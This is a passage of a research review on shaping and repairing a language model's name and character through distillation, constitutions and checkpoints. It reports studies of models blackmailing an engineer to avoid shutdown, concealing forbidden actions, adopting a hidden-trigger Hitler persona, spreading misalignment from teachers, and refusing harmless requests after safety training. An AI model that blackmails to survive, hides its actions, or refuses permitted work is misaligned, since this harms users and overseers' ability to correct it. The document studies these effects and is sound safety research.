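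Keeping the teacher fixed is the best-supported precaution. It stopped progressive misalignment in the experiment that tested it, and it reduced the loss of expressed doubt in Kim and colleagues' work. But a fixed teacher can't pass on improvements the student has made since training began. A developer who needs to update the teacher could wait until the new checkpoint passes tests of its behavior, though neither group tested this compromise.

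Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest using their selection method in reverse, to remove the harmless-looking prompts most likely to weaken refusals. They describe this as a loose first safeguard. The method requires examples of the unsafe behaviour to compare against, so it would be less useful for a change the developer hadn't anticipated.

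## Building an intended character from both kinds of data

Developers who want a model to have a particular character write a description of that character and use it to shape the training text, because neither kind of data produces a chosen character by itself. The model's own unaltered answers teach it nothing new on average, and another model's answers carry that model's style and sometimes its name. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this approach, which they call character training, but neither has published its full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. Their method trains a model first on another model's answers, then on its own writing.

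### From a constitution to preferred answers

The procedure starts with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote eleven constitutions. One describes a loving assistant, another ("flourishing") describes an assistant that puts the good of humanity first, and a third describes a deliberately misaligned assistant that hides harmful advice in helpful-looking answers. The student models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

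The first training stage has three steps:

1. GLM 4.5 Air, a model from Zhipu, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character.
2. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution.
3. Training teaches the student to prefer GLM's answer to its own.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x, let y⁺ be GLM's answer and y⁻ the student's plain one. The loss is

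$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the student during training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training makes GLM's answer e⁵ (about 150) times as probable as before and the student's plain answer e⁵ times less probable, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−z), where z is β times the bracket. Here σ(−z) drops from 0.50 to 0.27, so a pair gradually has less effect on training as the student's preference shifts toward GLM's answer.

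The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even if both become less probable. Maiya and colleagues added a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on GLM's answers, which works against this. They also added a penalty for moving far from the original model.

In each pair, GLM's answer is in character and the student's is not, but GLM's answer also has GLM's style. DPO rewards both differences. If the student had written the preferred answers itself, with the constitution in its prompt, the answers in each pair would differ only in character. Maiya and colleagues did not report how often their students gave GLM's name, but one sample written after this stage suggests that Llama, at least, kept its own. Asked for a biography of itself, the nonchalant version said that "Llama" was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

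### The student writes about itself

That biography came from the second stage, in which the student produces its own training text. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten prompts asking it to reflect on its character and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also had it hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing the same character on both sides. They then trained the student for one pass on all 12,000 transcripts.

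The student is meant to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave out. Using the student as the writer also draws on evidence that hidden traits pass most readily between models from the same checkpoint. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, which reduced the loss of variety that self-training can cause. In one conversation, two copies of a sarcastic model had a very detailed discussion about watching paint dry.

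### Measuring character by choices

Asking a model to describe its own personality is a poor test, because these descriptions only weakly match people's impressions of the model. Maiya and colleagues instead gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. The researchers repeated this 25,000 times with pairs from a list of about 150 traits, so each trait appeared in roughly 330 comparisons.

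They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard formula, the probability that a model chooses trait A over trait B is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A trait rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time.

Before character training, Qwen favoured methodical and formal traits, Llama a colloquial manner, and Gemma enthusiasm and anxiety. Training on the loving constitution raised the average rank correlation between the three models' ratings from 0.44 to 0.87. The ratings also became more spread out, which means that the models had stronger preferences. Although the constitutions described only the intended traits, training also made the models less likely to choose opposing ones, such as arrogance in the case of the loving and flourishing models.

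Some of the agreement may come from GLM rather than the constitution. All three students learned from GLM's answers, and Sun and colleagues found that training Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues made the two models hard to tell apart. GLM was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges can make the evaluation circular. Training each student with a different teacher under the same constitution would show how much of the agreement depends on GLM.

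### What the self-written stage adds

To test how deep the character went, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They used eight such instructions on 500 prompts and trained a classifier to identify which of the eleven characters had written each answer. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to being a generic assistant. Steering vectors preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models did best on average, and better than copies whose training had stopped after the GLM stage.

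Another test put the student into a conversation that had begun out of character. The original, untrained model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained student continued. The table shows the classifier's F1 score for the continuation, where 1 means it identified every character correctly. It also shows how often a judge found the fully trained model more coherent than the copy whose training stopped after the GLM stage.

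| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after the GLM stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence comparisons won by the two-stage model | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The second stage clearly helped, but the experiment can't show whether it helped because the student wrote the text, since it didn't include a comparison in which GLM or another model wrote the reflections and conversations. The students that got the second stage also trained on 12,000 more examples, 2,000 of them long conversations, and practice at long conversations could by itself help a model stay in character on a second turn. Maiya and colleagues list the amount, variety and source of this text as still to be tested.

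Training the student on its own unaltered text should change nothing on average, so part of the gain probably comes from a difference between how it wrote the text and how it trained on it. For example, it may have been given instructions during writing that were left out during training.

Maiya and colleagues concluded that character training had little or no effect on general ability, except in the misaligned models, whose constitution called for misleading answers. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are more than four standard errors. The loving versions of Llama and Gemma did not have this problem, and Qwen gained about ten points on a test of common sense, so the effect is hard to predict. A developer should check factual accuracy even when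 the new character is meant to be honest.

### Doing without an outside teacher

A developer can avoid GLM's style altogether by using self-distillation and adding the constitution to the teacher's prompt. If this works, then even with an empty prompt, the model behaves as though it had read the constitution.

Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-OPD*, tested this on a name. The student was Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, and the teacher was given an extra paragraph saying that the assistant was EdgeRunner AI, made by the company where the researchers work. They then removed the paragraph and asked 12 questions about identity, five times each. The model trained with standard on-policy self-distillation never called itself EdgeRunner AI.

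It failed because the teacher can only reward tokens that the student writes. If a student would say "EdgeRunner" once in a million answers, 10,000 training answers have only a 1% chance of containing the name. The same weakness of reverse KL kept students reasoning in English under a Spanish-speaking teacher, but here it blocked a change the developers wanted.

Lazaridis and colleagues solved the problem by showing the student the paragraph while it wrote half of its training answers, but training it on those answers as if they were replies to the plain prompt. Every version trained this way learned the name, with best rates between 52% and 67%. With about 60 answers per test, the differences between versions could easily be noise. Showing the paragraph for an eighth of the answers was also enough to teach the name.

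They then looked for the part of each answer that taught the name. For each token y_t, they calculated

$$e_t=\ln\pi_T(y_t\mid x,r,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where r is the paragraph and π_T is the teacher. If the paragraph raises the probability of "Edge" after "I am" from one in a million to 0.9, e_t is 13.7 nats. For a comma it will usually be close to zero. Training only on tokens with positive e_t produced a 50% naming rate. Training only on tokens with negative values, or only on those near zero, produced none.

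Training on whole answers produced a naming rate at least as high as training with this filter. When the extra text was a worked mathematics solution instead of a name, training with the filter lowered the student's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 53% to 39% at best, probably because the tokens that the solution made more likely were often the answer itself. During the name training, a separate penalty for moving away from the original model protected the model's mathematical ability. Without the penalty, scores fell by about six points.

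A character trait such as warmth should be easier to teach this way than a new name, because most models already write warmly some of the time and the teacher can reward those answers. The developer should keep the teacher fixed, since a teacher that changes with the student can gradually remove refusals even when its extra text is harmless.

### Why a second teacher can hurt

Some developers use one outside teacher model to write the answers for fine-tuning and another to score the student's attempts afterwards. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, found that this works worse than using the same teacher for both, which they call teacher consistency. On reasoning tests, mismatched teachers lowered scores by 3.7 points when the second teacher scored new answers throughout training, and by 6.8 points when it had scored a saved set of answers in advance. Wu and colleagues point out that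 Thinking Machines' published example had this mismatch, with answers from QwQ-32B and scores from Qwen3-32B.

A second paper from the same group at Nvidia, *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), attributes much of the problem to style. The student picks up habits of wording, layout and pacing from the first teacher, and the second teacher penalizes them as if they were mistakes. Suppose the student starts a sentence with "However" with probability 0.30, and the second teacher gives that word a probability of 0.05. The penalty for each use is ln(0.05/0.30), or −1.8 nats. If the student writes a wrong step with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives that step 0.01, the penalty is −3.9 nats. Twenty harmless uses of "However" then add up to about nine times the penalty for the one wrong step.

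*Lightning OPD 2.0* corrects for this by estimating the usual disagreement between teacher and student in two ways: for each token, and for each combination of position in the answer and how unlikely the token was under the student model. It subtracts the average of the two estimates from the teacher's score. If the teacher always gives "However" a low score, that score then has less effect, while a low score for a particular wrong step mostly remains. The correction raised average mathematics scores by 3.1 points in one student and 1.0 in another, and coding scores by 1.4 in both. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) supports the diagnosis, reporting that teacher and student disagree more on tokens related to style than on mathematical ones.

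In character training, however, a recurring habit may be what the developer wants to teach. A warm teacher model would prefer warm phrases in nearly every answer, so this correction would treat some of the warmth as style and remove it. A developer could use it when distilling mathematics from a rival's model, but probably not when distilling a personality.

The teacher's way of reasoning matters as well as its phrasing. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teachers of broadly similar ability for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student learned consistently more from the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested four Qwen3 teachers, and the highest-scoring one was the least effective. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that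 overlap grew during training only when teacher and student came from the same original model.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's own answers first can narrow the gap. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) explains that this makes the teacher's preferred tokens more common in the student's writing, so later scoring has something to reinforce. Lazaridis and colleagues used the same remedy for the name. The experiments on mismatched teachers all measured reasoning or coding, so applying them to character is an inference. Still, they favour the order in *Open Character Training*, where the student first learns from GLM, the only outside teacher, and then produces the later text.

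### Content against source

The wording of the answers may matter more than which model wrote them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

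The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had Claude write its answers with system prompt instructions to think carefully about ethics and be transparent, and removed those instructions before training. This is an off-policy form of self-distillation. The new answers explained why the harmful option was wrong as well as avoiding it, and the rate fell to about 3%.

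Three million tokens of a less similar dataset reduced the rate to about 1%, as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier scenarios had. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and revised the prompts, answered them while encouraged to follow Anthropic's constitution, and then rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution provided.

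| Training text for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful option chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers written with ethical instructions | 3% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, complete procedure | about 1% |

Claude wrote the text in every trained case, so these differences come from what it wrote. Self-generated data was clearly not enough. But Kutasov and colleagues never had another company's model write the same advice, so the results don't establish whether content matters more than source. To test this directly, researchers could have Claude and another company's model rewrite the same answers under the same constitution, then train a copy of the student on each set.

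The ethical instructions also had very different effects in the two datasets. They brought the rate down to 3% for the similar dilemmas, but the advice answers written with encouragement to follow the constitution barely lowered it until Claude rewrote them. A developer who puts a constitution in the prompt should therefore read the resulting answers, because the prompt doesn't guarantee good ones.

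Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents instead of conversations. A base model wrote fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution, and Claude wrote a larger set of invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. A large mixture of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail, so the improvement had to generalise from quite different situations.

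Their results also link a model's character to its name. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Testers should ask both questions, because a model can predict what its intended character would say without fully adopting that character.

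### Whether the character holds elsewhere

Training a model directly on the test scenarios can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour and a rich description of its character generalises better than giving it examples of good behaviour alone.

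Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can generalise better than its predecessors and still leave many situations uncovered. So a near-zero score on one family of dilemmas does not prove that a model's character is stable.

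A model's character can fail in long conversations. *The Assistant Axis*, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues published in January 2026, studied this in three open-weight models. They recorded the models' activations while the models played many different characters, and found that the main direction of variation ran from the ordinary assistant to characters very unlike it. A model's position on this axis helped to predict when it would start behaving strangely or harmfully. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, often moved the model away from the assistant. Keeping the activations within a fixed range along the axis made the model's behaviour more stable.

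The axis measures distance from a generic assistant, so a poetic or sarcastic model might score as having drifted when it is in character. A developer would need to find the equivalent direction for the intended character, or judge the answers directly. Maiya and colleagues' test with "Tell me more" covered only one further turn. A stricter test would run emotional and philosophical conversations for dozens of turns, repeat the trait choices at intervals, and compare students that went through only the GLM stage with students that went through both stages.

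## Repairing a name or character that training has damaged

A wrong name is the easiest damage to repair, because a developer can write down the correct answers and train on them. When a model has stopped following instructions or refusing harmful requests, nobody can write out everything it used to do, so the developer needs a source that still has the lost behaviour, such as an earlier checkpoint.

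### Teaching the right name

Identity data consists of questions about what a model is, paired with the correct answers. Earlier open models used small hand-written sets. The training mix for Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 24 examples, each repeated ten times. In July 2026 the Marin Community, which builds open models, finished a set of 896,422 conversations, about 100 million tokens, for a model called Marin's Latest MoE. Identity data is especially important for this model because its other training text includes material derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

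Many of the Marin questions simply ask for the model's name, its maker or the people who maintain it. The harder ones include:

- **False premises.** A user insists that the model is ChatGPT or Gemini, and the model denies it and gives its own name.
- **Upstream sources.** A user asks whether work by Nvidia, or data from other models, makes it someone else's model. The model acknowledges the contribution and keeps its name.
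- **The host.** A user assumes that the company running the chat also built the model. The model names its developer and replies that it doesn't know the host.
- **Unknown facts.** A user asks for something the developers left out, such as the release date, and the model declines to guess.

In one conversation, a user asks if the model is "basically a repackaged DeepSeek model". The model replies that it was trained partly on data derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM but is still Marin's Latest MoE, a more honest answer than a flat denial.

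GLM-5.2 wrote the users' questions, while the model's answers about itself come from fixed text, so they contain little of GLM's style. Because the text is fixed, some answers don't fit their questions. One user asks whether the organisation hosting the model also develops it, and the reply only lists who maintains it. Too many such pairs could teach a model to recite a stock answer whenever a question sounds like one about identity. The conversations are all in English, although some models give wrong names only in other languages. The Marin Community released the set without results from a model trained on it, so it is unclear how much better it works than a few hundred examples.

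Deleting names from the training text is not a substitute for identity data. Zhong removed every mention of an AI model or company, and the student models still learned to call themselves Claude from the way Claude answered. Replacing "Claude" with "Qwen" would change only the few answers that contain a name, and could create new errors, such as the claim that Anthropic made Qwen.

### A correct name with the wrong character

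A corrected name is weak evidence about a model's character. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 innocuous answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers requested the same unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, the trained model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

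The researchers then trained ten new copies with an added system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to make the odd answers look like something the user had requested. Nine of the copies almost never gave the false name when tested without a system prompt, but misaligned answers to other questions fell only from 11% to 6%. With the training prompt restored, the nine copies called themselves Hitler almost every time. Even with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies gave the name in up to 90% of their answers.

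This was an attempt to prevent damage during training rather than repair it later, but a repair could fail in the same way. For example, Kimi K3 stopped calling itself Claude within days, and nobody outside Moonshot knows whether anything else about the model changed.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The easiest repair is to release a checkpoint saved before the damage appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this on models that learned to write insecure code and then began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The paper reports that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, the developer could have avoided the misbehaviour entirely by stopping at a checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learned.

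Sometimes no single checkpoint has both the new knowledge and the old behaviour. On-policy distillation can then combine them, with the old checkpoint as teacher. Thinking Machines describes the procedure:

1. Give the damaged model prompts that call for the lost behaviour, and sample its answers. The company used 64 prompts at a time, with four answers to each.
2. Run the old checkpoint over these answers and record the probability it gives to every token.
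3. Score each token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. Update the damaged model to make high-scoring tokens more likely, then sample new answers and repeat.

The score for token y_t is

$$A_t=\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where π_old is the old checkpoint, which stays fixed, and π_θ is the model under repair. Suppose a damaged Qwen continues "I am" with "Claude" 40% of the time and "Qwen" 50% of the time, while the old checkpoint gives these names probabilities of 0.1% and 95%. "Claude" then scores −6.0 and "Qwen" scores +0.64. The developer never has to define the lost behaviour but, as with the EdgeRunner name, the model must still produce it occasionally.

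Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and then tested the method on it. The repair used general chat prompts unrelated to the company.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% its own chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 version after repair | 41% | 83% |

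The repair recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 version had lost in instruction following. The model's score on company knowledge also rose, perhaps because it had become better at answering questions. However, Thinking Machines didn't report repairing the version that had fallen to 45%, so it's unclear whether the method can undo severe damage. They also didn't test names, refusals or values. An old checkpoint should be able to restore these too, since it scores every token, but only if the repair prompts cover them.

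Restoring behaviour this way can take much less compute than training it again. In another experiment, the company improved a base model's mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the improved model back into the original. Distillation reached the same level in fewer than ten updates, while reinforcement learning took 70, and it used 50 to 100 times less compute.

Zhipu built this kind of repair into the training of its GLM-5 model. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), explains that training for one objective after another can gradually erode earlier skills. In a final stage, the model therefore learns from the last checkpoints of previous stages, which act as teachers on prompts from their own training sets. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". Other developers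 try to prevent the erosion. According to Hugging Face, Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teachers separately for Nemotron 3 Ultra and had them all score one student's answers.

Using an old checkpoint as the teacher also restores that checkpoint's faults. If it used to call itself ChatGPT, the repaired model may do so again. More serious faults can spread through the teacher's scores alone. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, where they used misaligned teachers to train aligned students. A Llama student gave misaligned answers 41.2% of the time after on-policy distillation, compared with 29.8% after fine-tuning on the teacher's filtered text. The on-policy student had written all of its own training answers, and filtering out the harmful ones made almost no difference. A developer should therefore test an old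 checkpoint before using it as a teacher.

### Repairing without a good checkpoint

A damaged model can't repair itself by training on its own unfiltered answers, because the average update is zero. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues therefore discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", so that training on a model's own answers would have some effect. A repair needs a signal that points toward the lost behaviour. Without an old checkpoint, that signal can come from a filter, an instruction or constitution in the prompt, or another model.

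Filtering alone may not repair a model. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with reasoning models that complied with harmful requests too often. In one test, they sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing, but one that it answers safely 20% of the time has only a 0.03% chance. The filter therefore mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well. Qwen3-8B's average failure rate on four safety tests rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after training. A filter that kept any safe answer might have worked better.

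Adding an instruction worked much better. Lee and colleagues told the model that each harmful prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, filtered the answers, and then trained on them without the instruction. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell to 4.5%.

The wording of the instruction affects the result, and a developer can test it before training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how often an instruction changed an unsafe answer into a safe one, which they call the flip rate. They trained three models with three instructions whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates produced less harmful behaviour after training. A developer could compare versions of a constitution in the same way, by measuring how often each one brings back the trait they want to restore.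 If no wording brings the trait back even briefly, the model has probably lost it or never had it, and the developer needs a different source for it.

### Comparing the sources of repair data

No published experiment seems to have repaired copies of one damaged model, some using its earlier checkpoint and others using a different model, and then compared their names, style and character, though three studies come close.

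Askin and colleagues damaged several models by training them on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport, then retrained them with the original model as teacher. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3-14B. The rates still fell to 3.3% and 0.4% when the training text was 800 of the same harmful examples, with the original model scoring every token. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples had caused the damage, so the result shows how much the scorer matters.

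In a separate experiment, fine-tuning damaged models on good answers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro also brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the good answers covered a different subject from the harmful ones. Because both sources of answers brought misalignment so close to zero, the test can't show which is better. It also didn't measure whether Gemini's answers changed the models' names or style.

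Such quick recoveries may be less thorough than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this depended partly on superficial differences between the good and bad data. When the researchers removed one such difference without changing the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

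Fu and colleagues compared three sources of safety training on five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from the same dataset. The table shows average scores across the five models, where higher is better.

| Training source | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Answers from a larger DeepSeek model | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Own saved answers, written with an instruction to refuse harmful requests | 85.7 | 64.8 |
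| Own new answers, scored by a frozen copy with an instruction | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Training on the models' own answers improved safety more than training on DeepSeek's, and on-policy training also preserved nearly all of their reasoning ability. But the DeepSeek answers came from an existing dataset built by a different procedure, so the two sets of answers differed in more than which model wrote them. The frozen copy was also a copy of the unrepaired model, made safer by an instruction, rather than a checkpoint from before the damage.

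Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write safety data from the same instruction, then trained each model on its own data and on the other's. The DeepSeek model's average failure rate on safety tests fell by 14.3 points after training on Qwen's answers and by 8.0 after training on its own. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on DeepSeek's answers and by 0.5 after training on its own. Training on another model's text can thus restore a behaviour more fully, but it can also damage other abilities.

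Using another model's answers makes the most sense when the fault was there from the start. A company that downloads only the final version of an open model may also have no undamaged checkpoint to return to. Lee and colleagues warn that their method relies on the student still having safety knowledge from earlier training, which a base model may lack. However, a student trained on another model's answers picks up that model's style, and possibly its name, and loses some skills. Having the student reword the answers first, as Yang and colleagues did in a different setting, may reduce these effects. Identity data should come last, because training on the other model's answers afterward could undo its effect.

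A developer who expects damage can also mix safety data into the fine-tuning itself. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that data the model generated preserved its safety better than public safety datasets did, and as well as the original alignment data.

### Checking the repaired model

Testers should give the same questions to the original, damaged and repaired models. Comparing only the damaged and repaired models can show an improvement, but not what the repair failed to restore. The tests should also cover the new skill the damaging training taught, since a repair can remove it.

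To test a repaired name, testers can vary the wording, language and system prompt as they would for any released model, but they should use questions that don't appear in the identity data. They should also ask ordinary questions about other AI models and ask the model to play a character. A model that responds to all of these with its own name and maker has learned to repeat them regardless of what it is asked.

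Tests of a repaired character should include some prompts that resemble the data that caused the damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat answers written by GPT-4.1. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard tests. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, much like the insecure code it was trained on, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard tests. At a rate of 0.41%, testers would need about 730 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

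Testers with access to the model's activations can check for traces of damage that its answers don't reveal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model damaged by training on insecure code and then retrained on good health advice. Its internal "toxic persona" feature became weaker but did not return to its original level. Such a result is a reason to test the model further, but it doesn't prove that the model will misbehave.

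Repairs can also make a model refuse harmless requests. After on-policy safety training in Fu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the harmless requests in one test, up from none. The training protected against some jailbreaks better than others. No attack that wrote the start of the model's answer succeeded against the repaired Qwen3-8B, but attacks that kept rewriting the prompt succeeded more often than after training on saved answers.

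Long conversations need a separate test that covers creative writing as well as emotional and philosophical topics, because *The Assistant Axis* found some drift in Gemma on writing tasks too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in identity and tone. Compacting the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reverse the drift. The models in the main comparison were continuing a session written by Claude, so the results don't show how far they would drift in their own sessions. But a long transcript of Claude's work is a good way to test whether the repair will last in a model that once called itself Claude.
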